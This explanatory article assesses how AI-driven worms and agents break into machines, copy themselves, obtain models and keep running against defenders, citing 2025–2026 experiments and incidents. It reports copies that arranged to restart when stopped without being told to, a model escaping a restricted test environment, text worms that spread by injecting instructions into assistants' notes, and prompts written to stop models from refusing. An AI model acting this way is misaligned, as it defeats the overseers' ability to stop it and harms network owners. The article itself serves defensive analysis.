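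Malware could also improve without any copy detecting anything, through the kind of evolution that *The AI Risk Spectrum* predicts. The PROMPTFLUX variant that rewrote itself every hour made each new version from the last, so it could in principle have passed on features that kept it hidden. But selection requires many copies that reproduce, and PROMPTFLUX had no demonstrated way into victims' machines. Each rewrite might also have destroyed useful features that the previous one had produced.

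Attack tools that a criminal runs from outside the victim's network are better placed to respond, because blocking one piece of malware leaves the controlling agent intact. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the frameworks in Google's November 2026 findings use models to write single-use malicious code, and adjust their tactics based on the result of each step. A signature for single-use code is nearly useless. The agent also gets real feedback, but it may show only that a step failed. An agent that can't tell whether a defender stopped its program or the program had a bug may spend its next attempt fixing the wrong problem.

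## Choosing and breaking into new machines

After defenders remove malware from a computer, it survives only if it is already running on other machines or can break into new ones. Worms usually break in with exploits, pieces of attack code that each work against a particular flaw. Defenders most need to know whether an agent that writes its own exploits would keep spreading after they had patched the flaws they knew about.

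### WannaCry and its one flaw

WannaCry got into computers through a flaw in an old Windows file-sharing system and disrupted hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. NotPetya used the same flaw later that year and caused more than $10 billion in damage, as Guan and colleagues recount.

WannaCry could not break into patched machines, but a great many machines had not been patched. The Toronto-led experiment of June 2026 tested an agent on newly published flaws, which organisations may not have patched yet, and on weaknesses that have no patch.

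### How the Toronto worm worked

Guan and colleagues built their worm around a single open-weight model from 2025, which they did not retrain. Small models tend to lose track of what they have found, repeat failed attacks and write faulty code. To compensate, the researchers designed the harness to use separate model calls at each step to propose a plan, rule out ideas that have already failed, pick an action, summarise the result and judge whether the agent is making progress.

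Each copy also reserved its target so that no other copy would attack the same machine, and the copies shared any passwords they found.

The simulated company had 33 machines, including Linux and Windows servers and small devices such as a printer and a camera. Some had published software flaws, and others had careless settings, reused passwords or mistakes in custom software. The worm started on one computer without a map of the network or a list of the flaws, but the researchers gave it working logins for three machines. They ran the experiment 15 times, and each time the worm operated for seven days without human help.

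On average, the worm identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator control of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines (70%) and started copies of itself on 20.4. The longest chains had seven generations of copies. Guan and colleagues give the share of the network exploited as 73.8%, but that figure is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities identified.

### Why attempts failed

The agent identified the right flaw in 82% of its attempts, but only 44% of exploitation attempts succeeded. About two thirds of the failures at this stage came from faulty attack code, in which the agent misplaced a quotation mark, chose a wrong setting or failed to carry the result of one step into the next. In another quarter, it identified the kind of flaw but could not locate it. When it failed to identify the flaw, it had usually hallucinated one or kept focusing on an ordinary service.

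The tested model was thus better at deciding what to try than at carrying it out, and newer models write more reliable code. The tested model did about as well against weaknesses that differ from machine to machine as against published flaws, which would be less likely if it were only repeating known attacks. It also did about equally well with and without Metasploit, a public collection of ready-made exploits.

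An attack that an AI agent puts together on the spot is usually less reliable than an exploit that a malware author has tested in advance. One of the 33 machines had the flaw that WannaCry exploited, and the agent took control of it in only 8 of 30 attempts.

Once the worm controlled a machine, it started a copy of itself there 88% of the time, mostly with tools the researchers had written. After failures, copies sometimes edited their own code before trying again.

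### Flaws newer than the model

Three machines had flaws published in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm took control of these machines in 41 of 67 attempts (61%), which is higher than its overall rate. Two of the three flaws let someone with ordinary access to a Linux machine gain full control, and the model needed only one document with public exploit instructions to use them. The model was best at this kind of attack, so the higher rate doesn't show that new flaws are easier to exploit.

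That document was in the worm's reference library. The isolated network had no internet connection, so the agent could not have searched for it online. The experiment therefore shows that a running worm can turn published text into a working attack, but it does not show that the worm can find new documents by itself. A conventional worm's operator can also send out a new exploit, but with an agent, the operator doesn't have to write and test that exploit for each kind of target.

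This could matter a good deal because attackers sometimes exploit new flaws before defenders patch them. Attackers exploited one of the three flaws, in a program called Marimo, within ten hours of its disclosure. For another, somebody released a working exploit before most versions of Linux had a patch. A worm that could exploit new flaws unaided would not need a skilled person to be available when they are disclosed.

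### What retries add

A worm that fails more often than it succeeds can still take most of a network by trying again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are alike and independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each try has a 44% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 82% with three tries and 94% with five. Guan and colleagues attribute much of the worm's spread to retries by different copies, since each copy reasons from scratch and may find something the last one missed.

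The worm's attempts varied widely in their chance of success, so it is a coincidence that the average success rate per attempt seems to explain the share of machines it took. The worm made about two attempts on each machine per run, and two attempts with a 44% chance each would succeed at least once 69% of the time, almost exactly the 70% of machines it took.

| Weakness on the machine | Could a vendor's patch close it? | Successes | Attempts |
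|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty custom web application | No | 15 | 15 |
| Linux flaw published in May 2026 | Yes, once available | 15 | 17 |
| Printer with a default password | No | 14 | 22 |
| WannaCry's Windows flaw | Yes | 8 | 30 |
| Windows server with a reused password | No | 9 | 40 |
| Custom website with an exposed database | No | 4 | 55 |
| Flaw behind the 2017 Equifax breach | Yes | 1 | 54 |

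The results for all 33 machines add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or 34%. The published 44% may give each machine equal weight, or it may leave out attempts that never identified the right flaw. If every attempt had the same chance of success, at either rate, the probability of at most one success in 54 attempts on a machine would be less than one in a million.

Repeated attempts achieve much less when some machines are far harder to break into than others. Suppose attempts succeed 80% of the time on half the machines in a network and 8% of the time on the other half. The average success rate is 44%, but three attempts per machine would compromise 61% of the network, compared with 82% if every machine had a 44% success rate. Five attempts would compromise 67% instead of 94%. The easy machines fall almost at once, so nearly all the later attempts go to the hard ones. If only one attempt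 in 54 succeeds, the worm would need about 37 attempts for an even chance of breaking in.

Attempts also affect one another. A password found on one machine may give access to another that earlier attempts could not break into. But a failed attack can leave a service unresponsive, which hurts the next copy's chances. The copies also run the same model, so they share its blind spots. The four machines with the lowest success rates all required attacks on web applications, where the model often hallucinated pages.

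Success does depend partly on luck, so retries help. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) tested four older models 100 times each against the same vulnerable server. The worst model fully exploited it in 25 runs and the best in 85, and one model used 98 different strategies in its 100 runs. A retry can therefore take a different approach, but it helps little if the model lacks the skill that the machine requires.

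### What patches would have stopped

A worm that carried only WannaCry's exploit could have broken into one of the 33 machines. Patching the flaw it exploits would have stopped that worm completely, but would have kept the Toronto worm out of only one machine.

The network's inventory suggests that the worm would probably have taken roughly a third of the 33 machines even if every available patch had been in place. On 18 machines, the only weaknesses were careless settings, bad or reused passwords and mistakes in custom software, for which there are no vendor patches. The worm took control of those machines 178 times over the 15 runs, or about 12 per run. On the other 15 machines, the route to full control included at least one published flaw. Patches would have blocked full control on five of these but left a way in, and the worm's design does not strictly need full control to copy itself.

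This is better evidence for a change in kind than the results on new flaws, because faster patching could not have prevented these attacks. However, Guan and colleagues report no comparison with a conventional worm on the same network. A script with a large exploit collection and a list of common passwords might also have compromised some of those 18 machines.

The test network had a weakness on every machine, no internal barriers and no active defences. The estimate therefore doesn't mean that the worm could get through a well-maintained network, where default passwords have been changed and exposed services closed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the experiment stronger evidence for adaptation than for covert operation, and argues that dividing the network, cancelling stolen credentials, isolating machines and patching would still cut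 off the worm's routes.

The experiment did not directly test how the worm would respond to a patch, because nobody repaired anything during a run. An accident in one run came close to testing what happens when defenders clean machines without fixing the weakness that let the worm in. The researchers had mistakenly packaged the network's administrator passwords with the worm, so they left this run out of their results. The copies shared the passwords and spread rapidly. After 80 hours, the researchers stopped the copies by hand but missed one, which used the same passwords to spread through the network again. In two other runs, copies arranged to restart if stopped, though they had not been instructed to.

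Defenders could have stopped the second wave by changing the passwords, even with a copy of the worm still running. They would have needed to know which passwords the worm held, which is easier to learn from a fixed list in a captured file than from a population of copies that keeps collecting new passwords.

### How long a copy has to last

The worm took about five days to reach half the network. It made about 66 attempts per run, or one every two and a half hours across all its copies. It spread at a roughly constant rate, then slowed as only the hard machines remained. Worms usually speed up as their copies multiply, and this one may not have done so partly because all the copies in the experiment shared a limited pool of processors.

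The same figures give a rough estimate of how quickly defenders would have to remove copies to stop their number from growing. The number grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before defenders remove it. The worm produced 20.4 copies from about 66 attempts, so a copy needed a little over three attempts to replace itself. Assuming steady growth, about 11 copies were running on an average day, and each made slightly less than one attempt a day. A copy therefore had to last about four days to replace itself.

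Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If detection took that long, even this slow worm would have spread faster than the company could remove it. But the worm did nothing to conceal its activity, so a company might have noticed it sooner.

The result depends heavily on the share of machines that are vulnerable. If only one machine in ten had been vulnerable, and the worm had spent as many attempts on each of the others, a copy would have needed more than 30 attempts to replace itself, which would have taken over a month at the same pace. Defenders can therefore hold back a worm of this kind by fixing most of their machines, provided they also find and remove the copies. A copy that is never removed can keep trying until an attempt succeeds.

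### Tests of copying

A worm has to install itself as well as break in, and earlier tests of AI replication mostly dealt with installation. RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests by Black and colleagues, divides replication into obtaining resources, copying a model's files out of their original location, installing them on new hardware and keeping them running. Air and colleagues report that with ten tries per task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a success rate above 50% in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. RepliBench scores these tasks separately, so a model can do well on it without completing a whole replication.

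In the same year, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole copying process but gave the agent access to the new machine. One open-weight model succeeded in 70% of attempts. The team's *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication* reports that more than ten models replicated themselves, including some small enough to run on a personal computer.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats the Fudan result as weak evidence that models could replicate autonomously and RepliBench as weak evidence that they could not. Neither study showed an agent replicating for long against realistic obstacles or required the agent to break into a machine before copying itself there.

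In tests Palisade Research published in May 2026, an agent had to find a flaw in a web application, use it to obtain a login, copy a model and its harness to the machine, and get the copy to answer questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs, or 6%. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 of 36, or 81%. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in none of 47 runs, and GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36. These commercial models had no access to their own files, so they installed Qwen, an open-weight model, instead of copying themselves.

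The rise from 6% to 81% came almost entirely from better copying, not better hacking. Opus 4 had already taken full control of the target in all 36 runs, and Opus 4.6 did so in 35 of 36. After getting in, Opus 4 usually failed to transfer the files or start the new copy. The target was evidently too easy to measure progress in breaking in. It had one simple flaw and no defences, and it stored a login where real web applications rarely keep one.

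Air and colleagues also ran a chain of attacks across computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave one instruction to a small Qwen model on the Canadian machine. The model broke into the American machine and started a copy of itself there, which attacked the Finnish machine, and so on. Each target had a different security flaw. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped it.

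This was much faster than the Toronto worm, but each copy had only one target, which the researchers had chosen and made vulnerable. Repeated tests with a larger Qwen model give a better idea of how reliable such chains were. Again leaving out refusals, the model succeeded in 19% of runs at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. With only one attempt at each step, a chain would complete all three about once in a thousand tries. In a real outbreak, copies would need to keep running after failed attempts and have many other targets.

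### Breaking into servers that also run sound software

In *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested only the ability to break into machines. The group, also led from Fudan University, built 300 servers around 30 published flaws in real software. They ran each vulnerable program alongside one or three up-to-date programs with no known flaws. They gave 19 models, all from 2024 and 2025, only each server's address and some general security tools.

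Success rates ranged from 10.7% to 69.3%, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro scoring highest. Each model had three tries at each server and needed only one success, so these rates are not comparable with the Toronto worm's 44% per attempt. If every try had the same independent chance of success, 69.3% over three tries would mean about 33% per try, but the servers surely differed in difficulty, as the Toronto machines did.

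The up-to-date programs are the closest these experiments came to testing agents against patched software. They did surprisingly little to protect the vulnerable program beside them, since the success rate was only about 7% higher on average with one up-to-date program than with three. But agents that kept attacking the up-to-date programs ran out of time or steps without getting in.

In 46% of the failed cases, the tools could not do what the task required, and in 42% the model used them wrongly. The agents got most of their attacks from Metasploit, which had no exploit for some of the flaws. Gemini exploited a flaw published after its training data ended by finding a ready-made exploit in Metasploit. These agents were choosing intelligently among attacks that other people had written. A worm that worked only this way would select attacks better than WannaCry did, but defenders could study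 the same collection and patch the flaws it covers.

The Toronto worm's results without Metasploit suggest that this is not a general limit, and its much more elaborate harness may explain the difference. Luo and colleagues also found that success correlated closely with a model's general ability. Every model in the Toronto, Palisade and Fudan tests came out before June 2026, so the best models available in December would probably do better.

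Better models could also make patching less effective by finding flaws that vendors don't know about and so can't patch. None of these three experiments measured this. Air and colleagues point to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found and exploited real vulnerabilities by itself and escaped from a restricted test environment, though that case involved no self-copying. A worm with the same ability could, in principle, enter a fully patched machine with strong passwords, and defenders would have to rely on dividing the network and detecting the intrusion.

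### Worms made of text

People also use the term "AI worm" for a piece of text that spreads between AI assistants. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) studies assistants that keep notes, check them on a schedule and post messages in shared channels. If an attacker posts instructions in a group chat, an assistant reads them and saves them in its notes. Later it rereads the notes, treats the instructions as part of its work and posts them in another channel, where other assistants read them.

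A text worm spreads through AI assistants by having each one do things it has permission to do. No break-in is involved, so patching the operating system doesn't help. Zha and Wang got text to spread through three assistant frameworks without adapting it to each one and without anyone clicking on anything. They also got assistants with few permissions to influence others with more. An earlier text worm, by Cohen and colleagues, spread through AI email assistants.

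Assistants often summarise what they read, which can destroy the instructions. Zha and Wang therefore used language models beforehand to search for wording that would survive summaries and paraphrases. The text may change as it passes between assistants, but it does not observe defenders or work out a response to them. In that respect it is closer to pre-programmed malware than to the Toronto worm, even though it runs entirely on language models. It also cannot choose new victims and reaches only the assistants that happen to read it.

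For the text to keep spreading, an assistant must save text from an untrusted source, read it back into its working context, and then take a risky action such as messaging other assistants. Zha and Wang designed a defence that tracks where saved text came from and restricts what an assistant can do after reading it. They prove that no worm of this kind can persist if the software enforces these rules, and the defence blocked every attack they had demonstrated. The proof depends on labels staying attached to untrusted text even after an assistant rewrites it.

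## What an adaptive agent needs in order to run

Conventional malware carries everything it needs to select its next action. An AI agent also needs a model, which most infected devices lack the computing resources to run.

An adaptive agent that loses access to its model has to fall back on pre-programmed evasion, because it can't work out a new response without the model. For example, malware on an infected camera might reach its model over the internet. If the internet provider blocks that connection, the malware can only follow instructions written in advance, such as trying a list of other models. How much this helps defenders depends on where the model runs and who can switch it off.

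| Source of the model | Who can cut it off | How fast | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account with an AI company | The company | At once, after it notices the misuse | Key and company's address in the malware, requests the company can read |
| Stolen key, or a model somebody left exposed | The owner, and for a stolen key the AI company too | About 24 hours in one case Google describes | Sudden bills, AI services newly switched on, the attacker's instructions |
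| Downloaded model on a compromised machine | The machine's owner or cloud provider | However long it takes to find the intrusion | Very large files, busy processors, constant traffic from other infected machines |

### CLOSEDQUORUM and its four AI companies

CLOSEDQUORUM, which Cisco Talos described in September 2026, uses accounts with AI companies. It is a 16-megabyte Windows program for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. It prompts up to four commercial models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini) to choose its next action from a fixed menu and carries out the one with the most votes, instead of getting orders from an attacker's server. SC Media's *First ‘autonomous AI C2 implant’ uses panel of models to vote* explains that DeepSeek's choice settles a tie, and that the other models take its place in turn if it refuses, is unavailable or replies in the wrong format. So the program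 can keep running when one company blocks it.

Fetterman worked out the design by reading the code, and development versions showed how an operator's keys would be added. The public version had placeholders instead of keys, so Talos never saw the whole process run, and it has not confirmed any use against victims. Clues in the file led to posts about stolen payment cards on criminal forums, which suggests that the developer was not an academic researcher.

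Using four models protects the malware well against outages and refusals. If each service failed independently 10% of the time, all four would fail together only once in 10,000 attempts. Using four models offers much less protection against an analyst, who would find all four keys in one working copy and could report them the same day. The malware would keep running until all the companies, which are in China, France and the United States, had acted. But defenders would have to persuade only four organisations, compared with more than 100 registries for Conficker.

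Replacing the keys would also be awkward. The developer builds them into the program, which receives no orders from an attacker's server, so an operator who lost all four keys would probably have to install a new version on every machine. PROMPTSPY's operators can send new keys only because they kept a command channel, which defenders can attack.

CLOSEDQUORUM also relies on Discord, a commercial chat service, to send its reports and stolen data to the attacker. Discord could close the account that receives them. Companies can't easily block Discord or the AI services outright, because their own staff may use them. Talos instead recommends looking for combinations of behaviour, such as an unfamiliar program that sends similar requests to several models within a short time and also contacts Discord. Talos concludes that autonomy "exchanges some human limitations for model and infrastructure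 limitations", as quoted by SC Media.

### Stolen access to models

Attackers can also use other people's accounts. Google calls this LLMJacking, and its analysts have found some criminals breaking into companies' cloud accounts and others reselling access to the models. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a thief who supplied a reseller called Jet Night and made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million. Help Net Security also reports that a botnet with leaked keys made millions of calls in about 24 hours before it lost access.

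Resellers' customers probably accounted for much of this traffic, but the figures show how much an agent could do before a key stops working. If attacking one machine takes 500 calls, 500,000 calls are enough to attack 1,000 machines. Revoking a key within a day is faster than most takedowns, but it still leaves an agent time to do a lot of damage.

The thefts were also easy to notice. Jet Night's supplier cost the victim about $2 a call, or some $3 million a day. At the same price, an agent making 500 calls a day would add $1,000 to the daily bill, which a large company might overlook for weeks. A cheaper model would cost much less. One group that collected keys from public code already tested them with requests too small to set off the owners' alerts. Google's figures come from discovered thefts, so they are weak evidence of how long a careful thief can keep access.

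There are signs that revoking stolen keys hurts the trade. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims found the break-ins and cancelled their keys. Average prices for AI accounts on criminal forums more than doubled in 2026, according to Google findings reported in Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026). Either tighter supply or growing demand could explain the increase.

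Criminals have also adjusted to losing accounts. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times article, says that some sellers promise a free replacement if the AI company blocks an account. Help Net Security reports that one attacker's server held more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services. A person or an ordinary script could switch to another key from such a collection whenever one fails.

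A simple model shows why the speed of revocation matters. Suppose an agent finds *r* new keys a day and each works for *L* days. It then holds *rL* working keys on average. If it finds them at random times, the chance that it has none at a given moment is

e^(−*rL*)

If an agent finds five new keys a day and each lasts a day, it has no working key less than 1% of the time. If owners cut the life of a key to two hours, this rises to 66%. These numbers are invented, and they understate how often the agent would lack a key, because an agent without a model would also stop finding keys unless a script or a person searched for them.

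### The agent that Symantec captured

In the summer of 2026, Symantec ran a decoy (honeypot) that posed as an unprotected AI service. The operators of an attack tool mistook it for a real model and sent it their full instructions. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes about 74 tools, including ones for scanning the internet, breaking into web applications, stealing databases and controlling a botnet. The instructions allowed up to 100,000 steps without a person's approval. They also included text meant to stop commercial models from refusing, so the operators evidently expected some refusals.

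The agent was supposed to find the models it ran on. Its tools could search for more leaked keys and exposed models. Symantec thought these tools suggested "a design meant to sustain itself" (TechRadar, *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*), in which each break-in could supply the resources for the next.

Symantec saw only the instructions, which the honeypot recorded without running the tools (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). A day later, the supposed model received a request from a different address to decode a script for installing cryptocurrency-mining software, and the honeypot did not run that either. TechRadar writes that the criminals stole login details, but the honeypot carried out none of the instructions, so its records are not evidence of this. Symantec did not say how many victims there were, if any.

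The honeypot received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from people or programs looking for models, trying stolen keys or checking for exposed settings. This shows that many attackers want other people's models, but it doesn't show that many run agents like the captured one. In *Proof Over Prediction*, the security company Zenity provides more direct evidence, reporting that its own honeypots recorded attackers using hijacked models to run agents against live targets. Zenity sells protection against these attacks, so it has a commercial interest in the finding.

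Symantec's success also suggests a weakness in this way of getting a model. An agent that borrows a stranger's model has to reveal its goals, its tools and much of what it has learned. Like a sinkhole, a decoy model would receive the agent's connection, but it would also receive the attacker's plans. Its owner could also send back bad advice, for example that a vulnerable machine is not worth attacking. The agent might protect itself by asking questions whose answers it already knows or by consulting several models, but both would require more calls.

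### Carrying the model along

An agent can avoid relying on AI companies or strangers' accounts by carrying its own model, but this makes it far larger than typical malware. The Slammer worm of 2003 was 376 bytes, small enough to fit in a single network packet. The largest model in Palisade's test was about 119 gigabytes, more than 300 million times as large. Sending it takes about 16 minutes at 1 gigabit per second, 2.6 hours at 100 megabits per second, and 13 hours at 20 megabits per second, a plausible upload speed for a home.

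Such delays would hardly matter to a worm as slow as Toronto's. Defenders could watch for such a large transfer, but an agent could hide it by spreading it over a week. The transfer would then use only 1.6 megabits per second, less than many video streams. During that week, though, the new copy would have no model of its own, and defenders would have more time to find it.

The Toronto worm's design reduces the problem by installing the model only on machines with powerful graphics processors. Copies on printers, cameras and ordinary computers send queries to those machines and wait for the responses. Only five of the 33 machines in the test network were meant to run the model.

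The model needs a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre processors over four years, most of them with enough memory. They base this on about $472 billion of revenue and prices of $25,000 to $40,000 each. Those figures give 12 to 19 million, so their estimate is somewhat high. Even 12 million is a large number, but it includes processors in well-guarded data centres that a worm may never reach.

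#### How well the Toronto worm supplied itself

Guan and colleagues tested the installation of the model separately from the worm's spread. They gave the agent administrator passwords for five machines and had it try to copy itself, start the model and launch a new agent that used it. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). On the same machines, it launched an ordinary copy, which could use a model elsewhere, in 93.8% of attempts. Most of the difference came from having to install and configure the software that runs the model. The researchers think better packaging would remove much of this gap, which is plausible because their other copying tools had already overcome similar faults.

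In the 15 main runs, Guan and colleagues ran all the worm's model calls on a shared pool of 30 graphics processors outside the simulated company, rather than on processors the worm had captured. Each run could make about ten calls at once, which they compare to having already captured a few suitable machines. One of the older processors in the pool could handle only about three at once. If processing power were the only limit, a worm with one such processor would need about 17 days, instead of five, to reach half the network. They acknowledge that their times may be optimistic for an attacker who starts with a single machine.

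This arrangement also made every copy in the main runs depend on the first machine. Each copy sent its requests to the model back through the copy that had launched it, up the chain to that machine, so disconnecting it would have left every other copy without a model. The full design is meant to avoid this by letting copies switch to another captured machine that runs the model, but the main runs did not test the switch. In Palisade's chain of attacks across four countries, copies did use models they had installed along the way, but on machines that the researchers had chosen.

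#### Where defenders could cut in

When the Toronto worm enters a company, it initially relies on models running on captured machines outside. If the company blocks those connections before the worm captures a suitable processor inside, the copies can no longer reason. Blocking the outside connection could be enough to stop the worm in a small office, or in most homes with infected cameras or TV boxes, because they may have no suitable processor. But it is hard to know which connection to block, since the model could be on any hijacked server and the agent may have several in reserve.

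In a larger company, defenders could prioritize the machines with powerful processors, but they would have to protect nearly all of them. Suppose the worm has a 70% chance of taking over each of five such machines and a 69% chance of then getting the model to run. If the outcomes are independent, the worm gets at least one working model 96% of the time. Even if defenders reduce the combined chance to 10% per machine, the worm still gets at least one working model 41% of the time.

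Attackers already run models on victims' equipment. ITPro's *‘We can assume that all threat actors are using AI’* reports that UNC6508, a Chinese-linked espionage group, hosted a model in compromised cloud accounts during a campaign against American medical facilities. In April 2026, Google's Mandiant unit found another attacker using hijacked cloud accounts to rent powerful processors at the victim's expense. An AI company can't revoke a model run this way, but the cloud provider can shut down the machine, and the victim may notice the bill. These cases show that attackers can get the hardware, but no worm was reported in either, so they don't show that an agent can keep getting it without help.

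### What revocation is worth

AI companies' controls can still hinder current attackers, although Guan and colleagues fairly dismiss them for the worm they designed. Criminals go to considerable trouble to steal or buy access to commercial models, even though they can download others for free. They may want better models or lack the hardware to run their own. In either case, revoking their access takes away something they need.

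Some attackers have prepared for losing access to commercial models by also using local ones. Help Net Security reports that the attack framework Google found on an exposed server in late 2026 was connected to several leading commercial models and to local ones. If its keys were revoked, it could probably keep running on the weaker local models. Guan and colleagues suggest that a future worm could start with its own model and add any keys it finds on the machines it enters.

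In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best downloadable models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). If the gap stays the same, an ability that attackers can get only through a revocable account in December 2026 will be available by the middle of 2027 in a downloadable file that nobody can recall.

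A six-month delay can still be valuable, given how much models improved on Palisade's copying test in nine months. Defenders could use the time to fix flaws that the stronger models find, as long as they have access to those models and someone installs the patches.

Epoch's figure probably also understates the disadvantage for an agent that carries its own model, because the best downloadable models are usually too large for one processor, and the Toronto worm had to use a model that fitted on one. Even with that model, which dated from 2025, the worm took over most of a network of badly maintained machines. To attack networks like that, attackers don't need access that an AI company can revoke. Revoking access would matter more if evading an alert defender required the judgment of the strongest models.

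## Tests against defences that respond

By December 2026, the best AI models could break into a carefully secured test network, but nobody was actively defending it at the time. To last, malware has to cope with people who notice it, remove it and block its return. Few experiments have tested agents against a defence that reacts, and their results are mixed.

### What each kind of test measures

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent has to exploit a weakness in a program or website to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. These challenges are easy to run and score, but they isolate single skills. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, says they also represent defensive monitoring poorly.

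A cyber range is a simulated network on which researchers test attack and defence. An AI agent has to break into one machine, search it for passwords and other clues, and use them to reach the next. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of automated hacking tests, concludes that ranges can measure how well agents move between machines and keep track of a long attack, but that they are too small, simple and unchanging to support conclusions about large companies' networks.

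Tests on live networks are more realistic, but the owner may have to restrain the defence. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) describes a trial of ARTEMIS, a harness that coordinates several agents, against human professionals. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, note that ARTEMIS outperformed nine of the ten people on a university network of 8,000 machines. The university's IT staff knew about the trial and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked. The result is therefore good evidence that an agent can find weaknesses in a real network, but it does not show how an agent would respond to being blocked.

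A test is informative about adaptive evasion only if the defence acts during the run and the agent has to find its own way around it. Detection also has to have consequences for the agent. If an agent can set off alarms freely, a high score is no evidence of stealth, and noisy behaviour is only weak evidence that the agent can't be stealthy, since it had no reason to try.

### From beginner puzzles to whole networks

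Early models performed poorly even without defenders. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in April 2026, reports that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. No model completed any of the institute's expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time.

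AISI also measures progress by the length of task a model can complete, judged by how long a human expert would need. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 16-minute tasks 80% of the time. AISI estimated in February 2026 that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, growing from 16 minutes to eight hours would take nearly two years. Models reached eight hours in well under a year. However, AISI had only six tasks longer than that, and Mythos Preview solved all of them every time.

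The Last Ones, the first range that AISI used widely, requires 32 steps to take over a small company's network. AISI estimates that this would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version of the model did so in 6 of 10. The later version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Neither range had active defenders or penalised agents for actions that would have triggered alerts. AISI therefore declined to say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

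### Zero Energy

AISI's next major result came from Zero Energy, a much harder range that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it without planting any route to the goal. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection (security software on individual machines), according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The agent starts without a login and has to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows systems.

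AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, counts 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra, with one further run cut short by an infrastructure fault. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were 80%, it would succeed 12 times in a row only about 7% of the time, so the true rate is probably higher.

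Besides trying known attacks, the models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools, according to AISI. An agent would need the same kind of reasoning to get around a countermeasure that nobody had described to it. But the obstacles AISI set up in Zero Energy did not change, so the agent could run as many experiments as its budget allowed. Against an alert security team, each failed experiment might reveal the agent.

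The endpoint protection worked automatically, but no person or AI system investigated alerts, isolated machines or changed passwords. Other conditions also favoured the models. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked patches released from September 2026 onward. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected servers without first breaking into an outer machine.

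The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI as calling the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". This is a reasonable judgment of the models' skill, because a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance might improve the results. But it does not show that the models would do at least as well against a defended network. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says the results are no evidence that a model "could evade a capable security operations team".

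But many organisations have no such team. Haigh thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks by themselves. He also expects downloadable models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027.

#### Outrunning the defenders

An attacker can succeed without stealth if it finishes before anyone reacts. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6. Air and colleagues cite a median detection time of ten days for intrusions in general. If a company had that median and were equally likely to notice an intruder in any hour, it would notice an attack within 15.4 hours about 4% of the time and within 42.6 hours about 12% of the time.

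An agent that behaves more conspicuously than a typical intruder would do worse than this. Speed also helps only with goals that the attacker can finish. A thief may need only one night in the network, but a botnet operator who sells attacks has to keep control of the machines for months.

### Better models or better harnesses?

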